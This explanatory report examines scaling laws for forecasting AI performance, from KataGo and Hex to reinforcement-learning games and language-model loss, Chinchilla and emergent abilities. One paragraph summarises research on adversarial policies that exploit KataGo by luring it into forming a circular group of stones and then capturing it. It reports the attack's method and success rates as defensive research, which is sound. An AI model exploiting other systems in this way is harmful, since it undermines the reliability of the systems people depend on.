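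The developers changed the network several times. On 27 January 2022 they switched self-play to a 60-block network, but continued to train the 40-block network on the same data. On 4 March 2023 they uploaded the first 18-block network of a new design. Each of its blocks contains smaller blocks, so its block count isn't comparable with those of the older networks. A larger version with 28 blocks followed in 2024. In August 2026 they moved to transformers, the kind of network used in large language models.

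### What KataGo's rating measures

Each new network plays rating games against other KataGo networks, and the developers fit Elo ratings to the results. They set the rating of random play to zero, so the ratings get very large. One 40-block network early in the public run had a rating of 13,226.9 ± 12.4. This rating can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, which comes from a different pool of players.

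Even within the pool, only rating differences between networks of similar strength are reliable. Wu explains that a lead of 1,150 points means that the stronger network wins three games out of four against networks that win three out of four against others, and so on through six steps, not that it would beat the weakest network 750 times for each loss. The developers also warn that their ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other.

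*Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program trained to exploit KataGo. The program won all 1,000 games against the run's top-rated network, which played without search, by getting it to form a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group. From December 2022 the run also trained on hand-written positions based on this attack, but a new attack beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games, even when that network used search.

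The rating also favours slow networks, because both players in a rating game examine about the same number of positions, however long that takes. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling a program's speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points. A network that takes twice as long per position therefore needs a rating higher by that amount to play equally well when both players have the same time.

A test from February 2024 shows how large the effect can be. In *modeling elo ratings for katago 18b and 28b networks*, chinchangyang (2024) had an early 28-block network play the 18-block network with varying numbers of positions per move, and fitted a formula for the win rate. With 100 positions each, the formula gives the 28-block network a lead of about 100 Elo points. But on the laptop used for the test, the 28-block network examined only 65 positions a second, compared with 100 for the 18-block network,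 and the two were equally strong when each had about five seconds per move. With the number of parallel search threads tuned for each network, the 18-block network was more than twice as fast, so it may well have been the better player in practice. The 28-block network was still in training, while the 18-block network was mature.

### How much the new networks added

The public run moderately improved the 40-block networks. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, a contributor who had trained a special network for a famous Go problem put the best 40-block network of June 2020 only about 250 points behind the public run's best 40-block network at the time of writing, probably early 2022.

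While the 60-block network was still in preparation, Wu wrote that it was not yet strong enough to make up for the extra computation. Enlarging the network had kept the earlier run near its log-linear trend, but that comparison used equal numbers of positions, so it also did not account for the slower speed of larger networks.

The 18-block design did better than the 40-block and 60-block networks when given equal time. KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!*, the release notes from January 2023, describes an early 18-block network as about as strong as the 60-block networks and much faster on many machines. Vargo, a user of the same forum as Wu, ran 50-game matches at one second per move. The 18-block network beat a 40-block network 36–14 and a 60-block network 43–7, leads of about 164 and 315 Elo points. With so few games, the first lead could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 270 points.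 In a 100-game match run by another user, PC_Screen, a later 18-block network beat the strongest 40-block network 65–35, a lead of about 108 points.

On these figures, the 18-block network was 108 to 164 points stronger than the 40-block networks. That lead is between two fifths and two thirds of the 250 points that the public run had added within the 40-block architecture. The comparison is loose because the 250 points come from ratings at equal numbers of positions, while the match results come from games at equal time. The new networks were also trained with better methods, and the matches don't show how much of the lead came from those methods and how much from the new design.

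Some of KataGo's progress also comes from changes to its code rather than from training. One release improved the search enough to add an estimated 75 points with the same networks, and a later one added up to nearly 100 points on some computers by recognising when different move orders lead to the same position. Anyone forecasting the whole program has to allow for such changes, as with chess engines.

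The official ratings may also understate what the current networks could do, because the developers keep the learning rate high during the public run. A group of users trained an official network further at a much lower rate. In April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* described the result as probably similar in strength to the official networks or slightly stronger. The gain seems to have been much smaller than the 229 points gained in 2020, so the earlier run is a poor guide to how much lowering the learning rate would add now.

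In May 2026, the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* announced experimental support for training transformers, along with a new procedure for adjusting parameters that "trains a lot faster" than the old ones. A forecaster extending the 28-block curve could have guessed from this that a move to transformers was coming, but not how much strength it would add. In August, AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reported significantly stronger analysis at the same number of positions and nearly the same speed. AI Sensei sells Go analysis and gave no match results, so its report supports an improvement at equal time but doesn't show how large it was.

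## Predicting game-playing strength from small training runs

KataGo's public training is a single long run, so a forecaster can only extend its curve and wait for the result. With a smaller game, a researcher can train hundreds of programs from scratch, fit a formula to the small runs and check it immediately against the large ones. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules work on a board of any size, so he could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the amount of training.

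### Hex and perfect play

Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play, using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network was a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved about 2,800 copies at various stages of training, and each pair of copies for the same board size played 1,024 games against each other.

Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at the rating of MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on Hex boards up to 9×9. A weaker player's rating is therefore negative and measures its distance from perfect play. Jones's best networks matched MoHex.

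Each training run followed a rough sigmoid, from random play up to a plateau. For every amount of compute, Jones then took the best rating that any network had reached, whatever its size. This compute frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and goes flat again at zero. On a board with b rows, the rising part is

Elo = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·b − 4,400

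This ceiling comes from the task itself. According to the formula, a program reaches it after about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP on the 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP on the 9×9 board. Each extra row multiplies the required compute by seven.

The slope is the same for every board, so small boards are useful for forecasting. Jones fitted the formula to boards up to a certain size and used it to predict the frontiers on larger ones. The error was small and fell exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. Unusually for an out-of-sample test, he was forecasting performance on a harder task rather than the result of a longer run. However, few tasks come in such a neat series of sizes.

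Elo ratings can mislead if players beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check, Jones rated all the networks again using only their games against one top network. The frontiers were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of 600 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 510. The log-linear form therefore looks more reliable than the exact slope.

### Why the curve is log-linear

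Jones compares Hex with a toy game in which each player draws one random number for each unit of compute it has, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice the compute therefore wins two thirds of the time. The first player's Elo lead is 400·log₁₀(n/m), which is 400 points for ten times the compute.

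*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Any system that makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in attempts, for any continuous distribution of scores. A log-linear rise in Elo is therefore no evidence that a system builds on what it has learned, because repeated independent attempts produce one too.

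Hex networks improved somewhat faster than that. At 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, a player with twice as much has an expected score of about 71%, compared with 67% in the toy game. Jones noted the resemblance but thought it might be a coincidence.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) shows that the log-linear law for Elo is equivalent to a power law for playing strength. It gives each player a strength γ such that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The Elo rating is then 400·log₁₀(γ), plus a constant. If strength grows with compute C as C^α, the rating rises by 400α points per tenfold increase in compute. α is 1 for the toy game and about 1.3 for Hex.

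### Trading training compute for computation at play

A Hex program's rating also depends on how many positions it searches before each move. The main experiment used 64 positions. Jones then varied this number from 1 to 512 on the 9×9 board and found that each network's rating followed a sigmoid curve as the number increased.

He then compared different ways of reaching the same rating. Training a network with ten times as much compute reduced the computation it needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. If one network needs to search 64 positions per move to reach a rating, a network with ten times the training could reach it by searching only about four. No further reduction is possible once the search is down to a single position.

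Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation through search during a game than through training. He thinks search takes less because it only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. But the program is trained once and searches at every move, so extra training becomes the better choice if the program will play enough games.

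Because the search curves bend, a straight line fitted to small searches would overestimate the rating for large enough searches. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) instead fits a formula whose slope can change. For one of Jones's networks, this formula accurately extrapolated the rating to larger searches.

Larger networks need more computation for each position, so they search fewer positions when computation per move is fixed. Neumann and Gros tested Connect Four networks of different sizes under this constraint. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. The trend continued to larger networks when players had more computation per move. KataGo's larger networks had the same problem when playing at equal time.

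### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros tested AlphaZero on two further games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five pieces, and rotate a quarter of the board after placing each piece. A player has at most seven legal moves per turn in Connect Four and at most 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros trained each network size six times from different random starting points, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

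Despite the differences between the games, the results were almost identical. In both, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. When every network trained long enough that compute was not the limit, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in one game and 0.87 in the other.

In Hex, the slope against compute is more than twice as steep. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but suggest that the games may differ in kind, or that Jones's slope may be steeper because he varied the depth of his networks as well as their width. Until someone explains the difference, a forecaster has to measure the slope separately for each game.

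The two exponents also determine the best network size for a given compute budget. If strength grows as C^0.55 along the frontier and as N^0.88 with the number of parameters N, the best N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The measured best sizes closely matched this prediction. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more training. The most efficient runs stopped long before the network had finished improving, so the strength at which a single network plateaus is a poor guide to what a larger budget could achieve.

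As in Hex, the log-linear trend broke only near perfect play. Connect Four networks beyond the break were within 10 Elo points of a program that solves the game exactly. The largest Pentago networks came close to the level of a benchmark that combined the best trained network, ten times the usual search, and a four-terabyte database of perfect moves for the first part of the game.

Whether a measure of playing strength has a ceiling affects whether a richer developer stays ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant, while both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any bounded measure but keeps growing on a log-linear measure without a ceiling. In Hex, the richer developer's lead would grow until that developer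 reached perfect play, then shrink to nothing as the other caught up. Nobody knows how far away that ceiling is in Go on a full-sized board.

### Games in which bigger networks do worse

In Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them, ratings rose with network size and then fell, so that the largest networks were clearly weaker than medium-sized ones. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format was the cause, because the Oware networks received seed counts while the networks for the other games received only zeros and ones.

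Neumann and Gros later found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). They counted how often each board position occurred in self-play. In Connect Four and Pentago, the n-th most common position occurred with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1. Networks evaluated the common positions best, and larger networks evaluated rarer positions better than smaller networks did. Novikov's simple learner likewise masters the common situations first.

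The most common positions in Connect Four are openings, because the number of possible positions keeps growing as players add pieces. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings become common in the training data even though they matter little for playing strength, since a search can usually find the right move on its own.

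In Oware, larger networks evaluated these late positions better but openings worse. During the largest network's training, its error on openings fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on endings kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because the value of an opening changes as the players improve. The value of a nearly finished game hardly changes, so the network keeps what it has learned about endings.

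Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the drop was not caused by a ceiling on play. But the explanation is incomplete. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the evidence for Checkers is weaker. The analysis also left out positions that occurred only once, which were most of the positions the networks encountered. Still, a forecaster who extended the rising part of the Oware curve would have predicted higher ratings for the largest networks, when their ratings actually fell.

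### Measuring a game with one player

The mean score is the obvious measure of strength in a single-player game, but it can rise unevenly even if skill grows smoothly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter that generates new levels. The player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Reaching a mean score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

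Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the smallest amount of training compute with which any network in a family reaches the same score. If the cheapest way to reach a mean score of 15 takes 10^16 FLOP, every agent with that score has an intrinsic performance of 10^16. With N for network size and E for the number of interactions with the game, intrinsic performance I approximately followed

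I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

The other symbols are positive constants. If N or E is too small, its term dominates the right-hand side and limits performance. The law held in several games after an initial period of training, and it shows how to divide a budget between a larger network and more practice.

Intrinsic performance can't forecast how good an agent will become. The best agent trained with 10^19 FLOP has an intrinsic performance of 10^19 by definition, but this doesn't predict its score if nobody has trained such an agent. Hilton and colleagues note that predicting unseen levels of performance requires a measure that varies smoothly with compute. They found one for CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails. This measure, the ratio of failures to successes, fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in the easy version and 0.48 in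 the hard one.

### The design of the Starpilot and Craftax study

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind created a measure of this kind by turning single-player games into contests. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one that scored higher on an instance won that contest, and a tie gave each agent half a win. They then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates, with random play set to zero.

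This method uses only the order of the scores. An agent's one-point win on an instance counts the same as a twenty-point win, so the size of a ten-point bonus cannot by itself produce a sudden jump.

Zheng and colleagues used Starpilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat with a series of levels. They trained all agents with A2C, a method in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The study had two stages, because a forecast from small runs has little use if the settings for the large run are badly chosen.

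The first stage covered the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update of the parameters. For seven compute budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP, the researchers tried seven values of each setting on four network sizes. They fitted power laws to the best settings up to 10^16 FLOP and tested the laws' predictions at 10^17. In Starpilot, the predicted settings gave a mean score of 32.02, compared with 32.3 for the best settings the researchers found. In Craftax, the scores were 63.46 and 64.76. The researchers then refitted the laws with the 10^17 runs included.

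In the second stage, they trained networks of several sizes at each of six budgets between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP, with ten runs per size. At each budget they fitted a parabola to the ratings, and its peak gave the best size and rating. They fitted the laws for size and rating only to the budgets from 10^15 to 10^17, so the runs at 10^18 were an out-of-sample test.

The law for size did well on this test. For Starpilot, it predicted a network 31% larger than the best one, but that network rated only 8 Elo points lower. For Craftax, the predicted size was 3% too large, and that network rated 25 points below the best. Finally, Zheng and colleagues increased compute tenfold again, to 10^19 FLOP, and trained one network size per game, using the size and settings calculated from their laws.

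### The forecasts and the results

The fitted law for Starpilot is

Elo = 240.97·log₁₀(C) − 3,186

At 10^19 FLOP the logarithm is 19, so the forecast is 240.97 × 19 − 3,186, or about 1,392. The measured rating was 1,312. For Craftax, the slope is 223.86 and the constant is −1,987, so the forecast is about 2,267. The measured rating was 2,186.

| Game and training compute | Forecast Elo | Measured Elo | Forecast minus measured |
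|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10^18 FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax, 10^18 FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| Starpilot, 10^19 FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax, 10^19 FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

An agent as strong as forecast would be expected to score about 61% against the agent that Zheng and colleagues trained. The error looks larger in terms of compute. On the fitted lines, the measured ratings correspond to about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP for Starpilot and 4.4 × 10^18 for Craftax, so the large runs performed only as well as the lines predict for less than half their compute.

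These are good forecasts for a hundredfold extrapolation. The KataGo forecast in the previous section was 182 points too high after only a threefold extrapolation. But that forecast followed a single network, while Zheng and colleagues chose a larger network for each larger budget.

Log-linear laws for the mean score did much worse. In Starpilot, the law fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit the small runs, and its error at 10^18 FLOP was very large.

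The drawback of using Elo is that the forecast does not predict the benchmark score, so the large Craftax run's 54.0% could not have been derived from it. The best earlier published result was 20.6%. However, the large run used 135 billion frames of play and the earlier agent used 4 billion, so part of the improvement comes from the extra practice.

### Noise or the start of a bend

Both forecasts at 10^19 FLOP were about 80 points too high, which might mean that the curves are starting to level off, but the direction of the errors alone is weak evidence of this. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, both would be too high by chance a quarter of the time, and at 10^18 FLOP one forecast was too high and the other too low.

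A slightly wrong slope could also explain the size of the errors. The fitted budgets centre on 10^16 FLOP, three tenfold steps below the large run, so a slope error of 27 points per step would produce a miss of about 80 points. Each line is fitted to only five budgets. With a typical scatter of 12 points around the line, the standard formula for a straight-line fit with independent errors would put an 80-point miss just inside the 95% range.

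The Starpilot results fit this explanation. A slope 27 points too steep should have made the forecast at 10^18 FLOP about 53 points too high, and it was 41 points too high. The Craftax results do not fit it, because the forecast at 10^18 FLOP was 45 points too low.

With networks of the recommended size at both budgets, the Starpilot rating rose by 210 points from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, not far below the 241 that the law predicts. The Craftax rating rose by only 123, about half the predicted 224. Craftax therefore gives more reason to suspect a bend, unless its result at 10^18 FLOP was high by chance.

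A shortfall at 10^19 FLOP could also come from the choice of settings. Zheng and colleagues tried only one network size there, and they had extrapolated its learning rate and batch size a hundredfold. At 10^18 FLOP, using the recommended size instead of the best one lowered performance by 8 points in Starpilot and 25 in Craftax. Similar drops at 10^19 would explain part of the 80 points, but a drop large enough to explain all 80 would mean the law for network size had become much less accurate.

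A real bend has been observed before, in agents for a two-player version of the video game Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues measured the agents with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, and the ratings followed the expected law except at the highest levels. Hilton and colleagues conjectured that their family of networks had a maximum attainable rating, but they had too little data at those levels to choose a formula for it.

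Training several network sizes at 10^19 FLOP would show whether the recommended size caused the error. A run at 10^20 FLOP would test the slope. If the Starpilot line is too steep, its forecast there should be about 107 points too high. A much larger error would suggest that the trend bends.

### When one skill displaces another

In Craftax, the ranking of a larger and a smaller network also reversed at budgets far below those used for the Elo forecast. The larger network did better at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. Someone who had seen only the first two budgets might have concluded that smaller networks do better at larger budgets.

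Zheng and colleagues trace this to a rule of the game. On most levels, the player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but on the first level the door is always open. That door is inside a mountain, and finding the way in is harder than fighting, so the agents learned to fight before they learned to enter the dungeon behind the door. Once they learned to enter the dungeon, which brings greater rewards, they stopped fighting, although fighting still earned points.

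Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent needs more capacity to add a skill but can reuse existing capacity when it swaps one skill for another. The larger network's extra capacity would therefore have been of little use during the swap, while the smaller network, which needed less computation per frame, could practise more with the same total computation. The agents' records fit this explanation, since success at entering the dungeon rose while success at defeating enemies fell. One could test it by locking the first door until the agent has defeated eight enemies, which should make the reversal disappear.

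They connect the swap with ray interference, a cause of plateaus that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) describe in *Ray Interference*. It requires that learning one skill makes another worse, which can happen when both depend on the same parameters. It also requires that the agent's current behaviour determines what it can learn from.

The simplest example has two situations, each with a different correct action. Let J be the probability that the agent chooses correctly in one of them. If someone shows the agent the correct action, the learning signal is proportional to 1 − J. If the agent learns from rewards for its own choices, the signal is proportional to J(1 − J), because an agent that rarely tries the correct action is rarely rewarded for it. At J = 0.01, the signal from rewards is a hundred times weaker than the signal from being shown the correct action.

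Suppose the agent starts out slightly better in the first situation. Learning the first action makes it less likely to choose the second, even where the second is correct. Once it has mastered the first situation, it has almost no signal for learning the other, so its overall performance stays flat for a long time before rising again. In experiments with eight situations, Schaul and colleagues found runs with several such plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The long plateaus largely vanished when each situation had its own network or when the agent practised with random actions, so they were a product of the training method.

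Zheng and colleagues doubt that a scaling law exists for every environment, because the reversal in Craftax depended on both the game's rules and the learning method. They tested only A2C, and a different method might learn the same skills in another order or without losing any. Because of the reversal, they also had to leave the 10^14 budget out of their Craftax fits for learning rate and batch size, so those laws describe only part of the training range. On later levels of Craftax the agent has to fight to progress, so the same swap should not recur, but other skills could still displace each other at untested budgets.

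## Predicting a language model's loss and its benchmark scores

Forecasts of a language model's loss have held over longer extrapolations than the hundredfold ones Zheng and colleagues tried in games. It is harder to forecast the scores people care about, such as the share of exam questions or programming problems a model gets right.

### What the loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives the actual next token probability p, its loss at that point is −ln(p). The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

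Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text, usually text the model has not seen. They report the result in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model with an average loss of 2 nats does as well as one that gives every actual token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

A language model's average loss depends on which text researchers use and how they split it into tokens. Like Elo ratings from different pools of players, losses from different studies are usually not comparable.

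### From Kaplan's laws to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When only the number of parameters N limited a model, its loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

so doubling N lowered the loss by about 5%. They found similar laws for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute spent in the best way, with an exponent of 0.050.

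These laws predict that the loss keeps falling toward zero, but Kaplan and colleagues explained that they must eventually fail because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The laws also contradict each other at large scale. The most efficient use of compute adds text so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for text allows. The two predictions meet at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, but they warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

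"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. It advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did increase model size much faster than text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

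Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, on a schedule that matches the run's planned length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so when they measured loss partway through a run, the learning rate had not finished falling. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. KataGo's rating similarly jumped during its long run after the developers cut the learning rate. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve of best achievable loss against scale bends slightly, so the smallest runs give a different forecast from the larger ones.

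To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, nearly 200 times the largest budget in one of their sets of experiments. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard text collection. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

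The result strongly supports training smaller models on more text, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla's size was the best, since the researchers trained only one model at that budget. Chinchilla also used a different procedure for adjusting its parameters, which lowered the loss in small comparisons, so part of the improvement may have come from that procedure.

### How far the floor moved

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

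L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The floor, 1.69, is the estimated loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are about 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, which gives a loss of about 1.94. On this estimate, Chinchilla was about 0.25 nats above the floor, and two thirds of that gap came from limited text.

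Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. When they fitted the same formula, they got quite different constants:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table gives the results of both formulas for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the parameters and training text, which takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

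| | Original formula | Re-fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla: extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla: predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 100 times the compute: predicted loss | 1.814 | 1.886 |

The two formulas' predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 0.04 nats, but their floors differ by 0.13. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original formula predicts a loss slightly below the re-fitted floor, which is impossible under the re-fitted formula. The re-fit also shrinks the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the floor by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16 nats.

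The original fit had two faults. The published exponents were rounded, which alone raised the estimated effect of limited text by about 13%. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed the second fault.

Stopping early also made the fit look far too certain. The reported range for the exponent that determines the best model size was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered data from the graph and found a range more than forty times as wide.

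The main advice still holds after the re-fit. The re-fitted formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original formula implied about 70, which contradicted the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods. The floor is much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate a standard error of 0.03, but this assumes that the formula has the right form. The graph's colour scale starts at 2.00 nats, so both estimates of the floor are extrapolated below the measured losses.

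### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any results from that run, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate.

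A close match between predicted and actual loss is a less demanding test than it may seem, because loss changes slowly with compute. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute, divided well between model size and training text, removes only about a third of the gap between the loss and its floor. For a model like Chinchilla, an error of 0.02 nats, or 1% of the loss, corresponds to roughly a twofold difference in compute. A loss forecast can therefore be accurate even though, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found, equally good fits can give many-fold different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

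OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. It used the formula

−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. If a model solves every problem in half of its attempts, the left side is 0.69. As compute C grows, the left side approaches zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished.

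OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other predictions were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is good evidence that some benchmark results are predictable. But the formula requires a measurable pass rate, so it can't cover problems that small models almost never solve, which are the ones for which a forecast would be most useful. GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67.0% includes the 15 hardest problems and was not the quantity OpenAI predicted. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which it does not disclose.

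OpenAI also gives an example where extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why scores are harder to predict

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that forecasts of benchmark scores often have two steps. The forecaster fits one curve to predict loss from compute and another to predict the score from loss. The second curve can be steep even when the first is smooth.

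Suppose a question has a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
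| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 49. On a test of 100 such questions, models with accuracies of 0.25 and 0.50 per token would both most likely score zero.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a scaling law from this reasoning. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, the chance of a fully correct answer is about exp(−cN^(−α)), where c is larger for longer or harder answers. This has the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval, with model size in place of compute. Forecasters could therefore predict the logarithm of the pass rate, which changes smoothly, and convert it to a score.

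Another difficulty is that the average loss covers all kinds of text, while a benchmark score may depend on a small part of what the model has learned. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can have substantially different scores. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that loss corresponds closely to capability if the training data stay the same, even when researchers change the model's size, design or way of splitting text into tokens. These findings are compatible if models with equal losses score differently mainly because their training data differ. A curve that predicts scores from loss should then be fairly reliable within one developer's series of models, until the developer changes the data.

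### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

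Another example is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later scored above chance without a major change of architecture, so the earlier models' scores did not mark a ceiling.

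Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence is a "mirage" created by the choice of measure. All-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a jump, as in the ten-token example. A measure that gives partial credit should show the improvement as steady.

Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this view. On six tasks with sudden jumps in score, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose one answer rather than get a long string of tokens right. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the score would jump.

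A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so Du, Zeng and colleagues tested continuous measures in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They used the probability a model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, both measures began to improve only once the loss on general text had fallen below a threshold, so the choice of measure can't explain every jump in benchmark scores.

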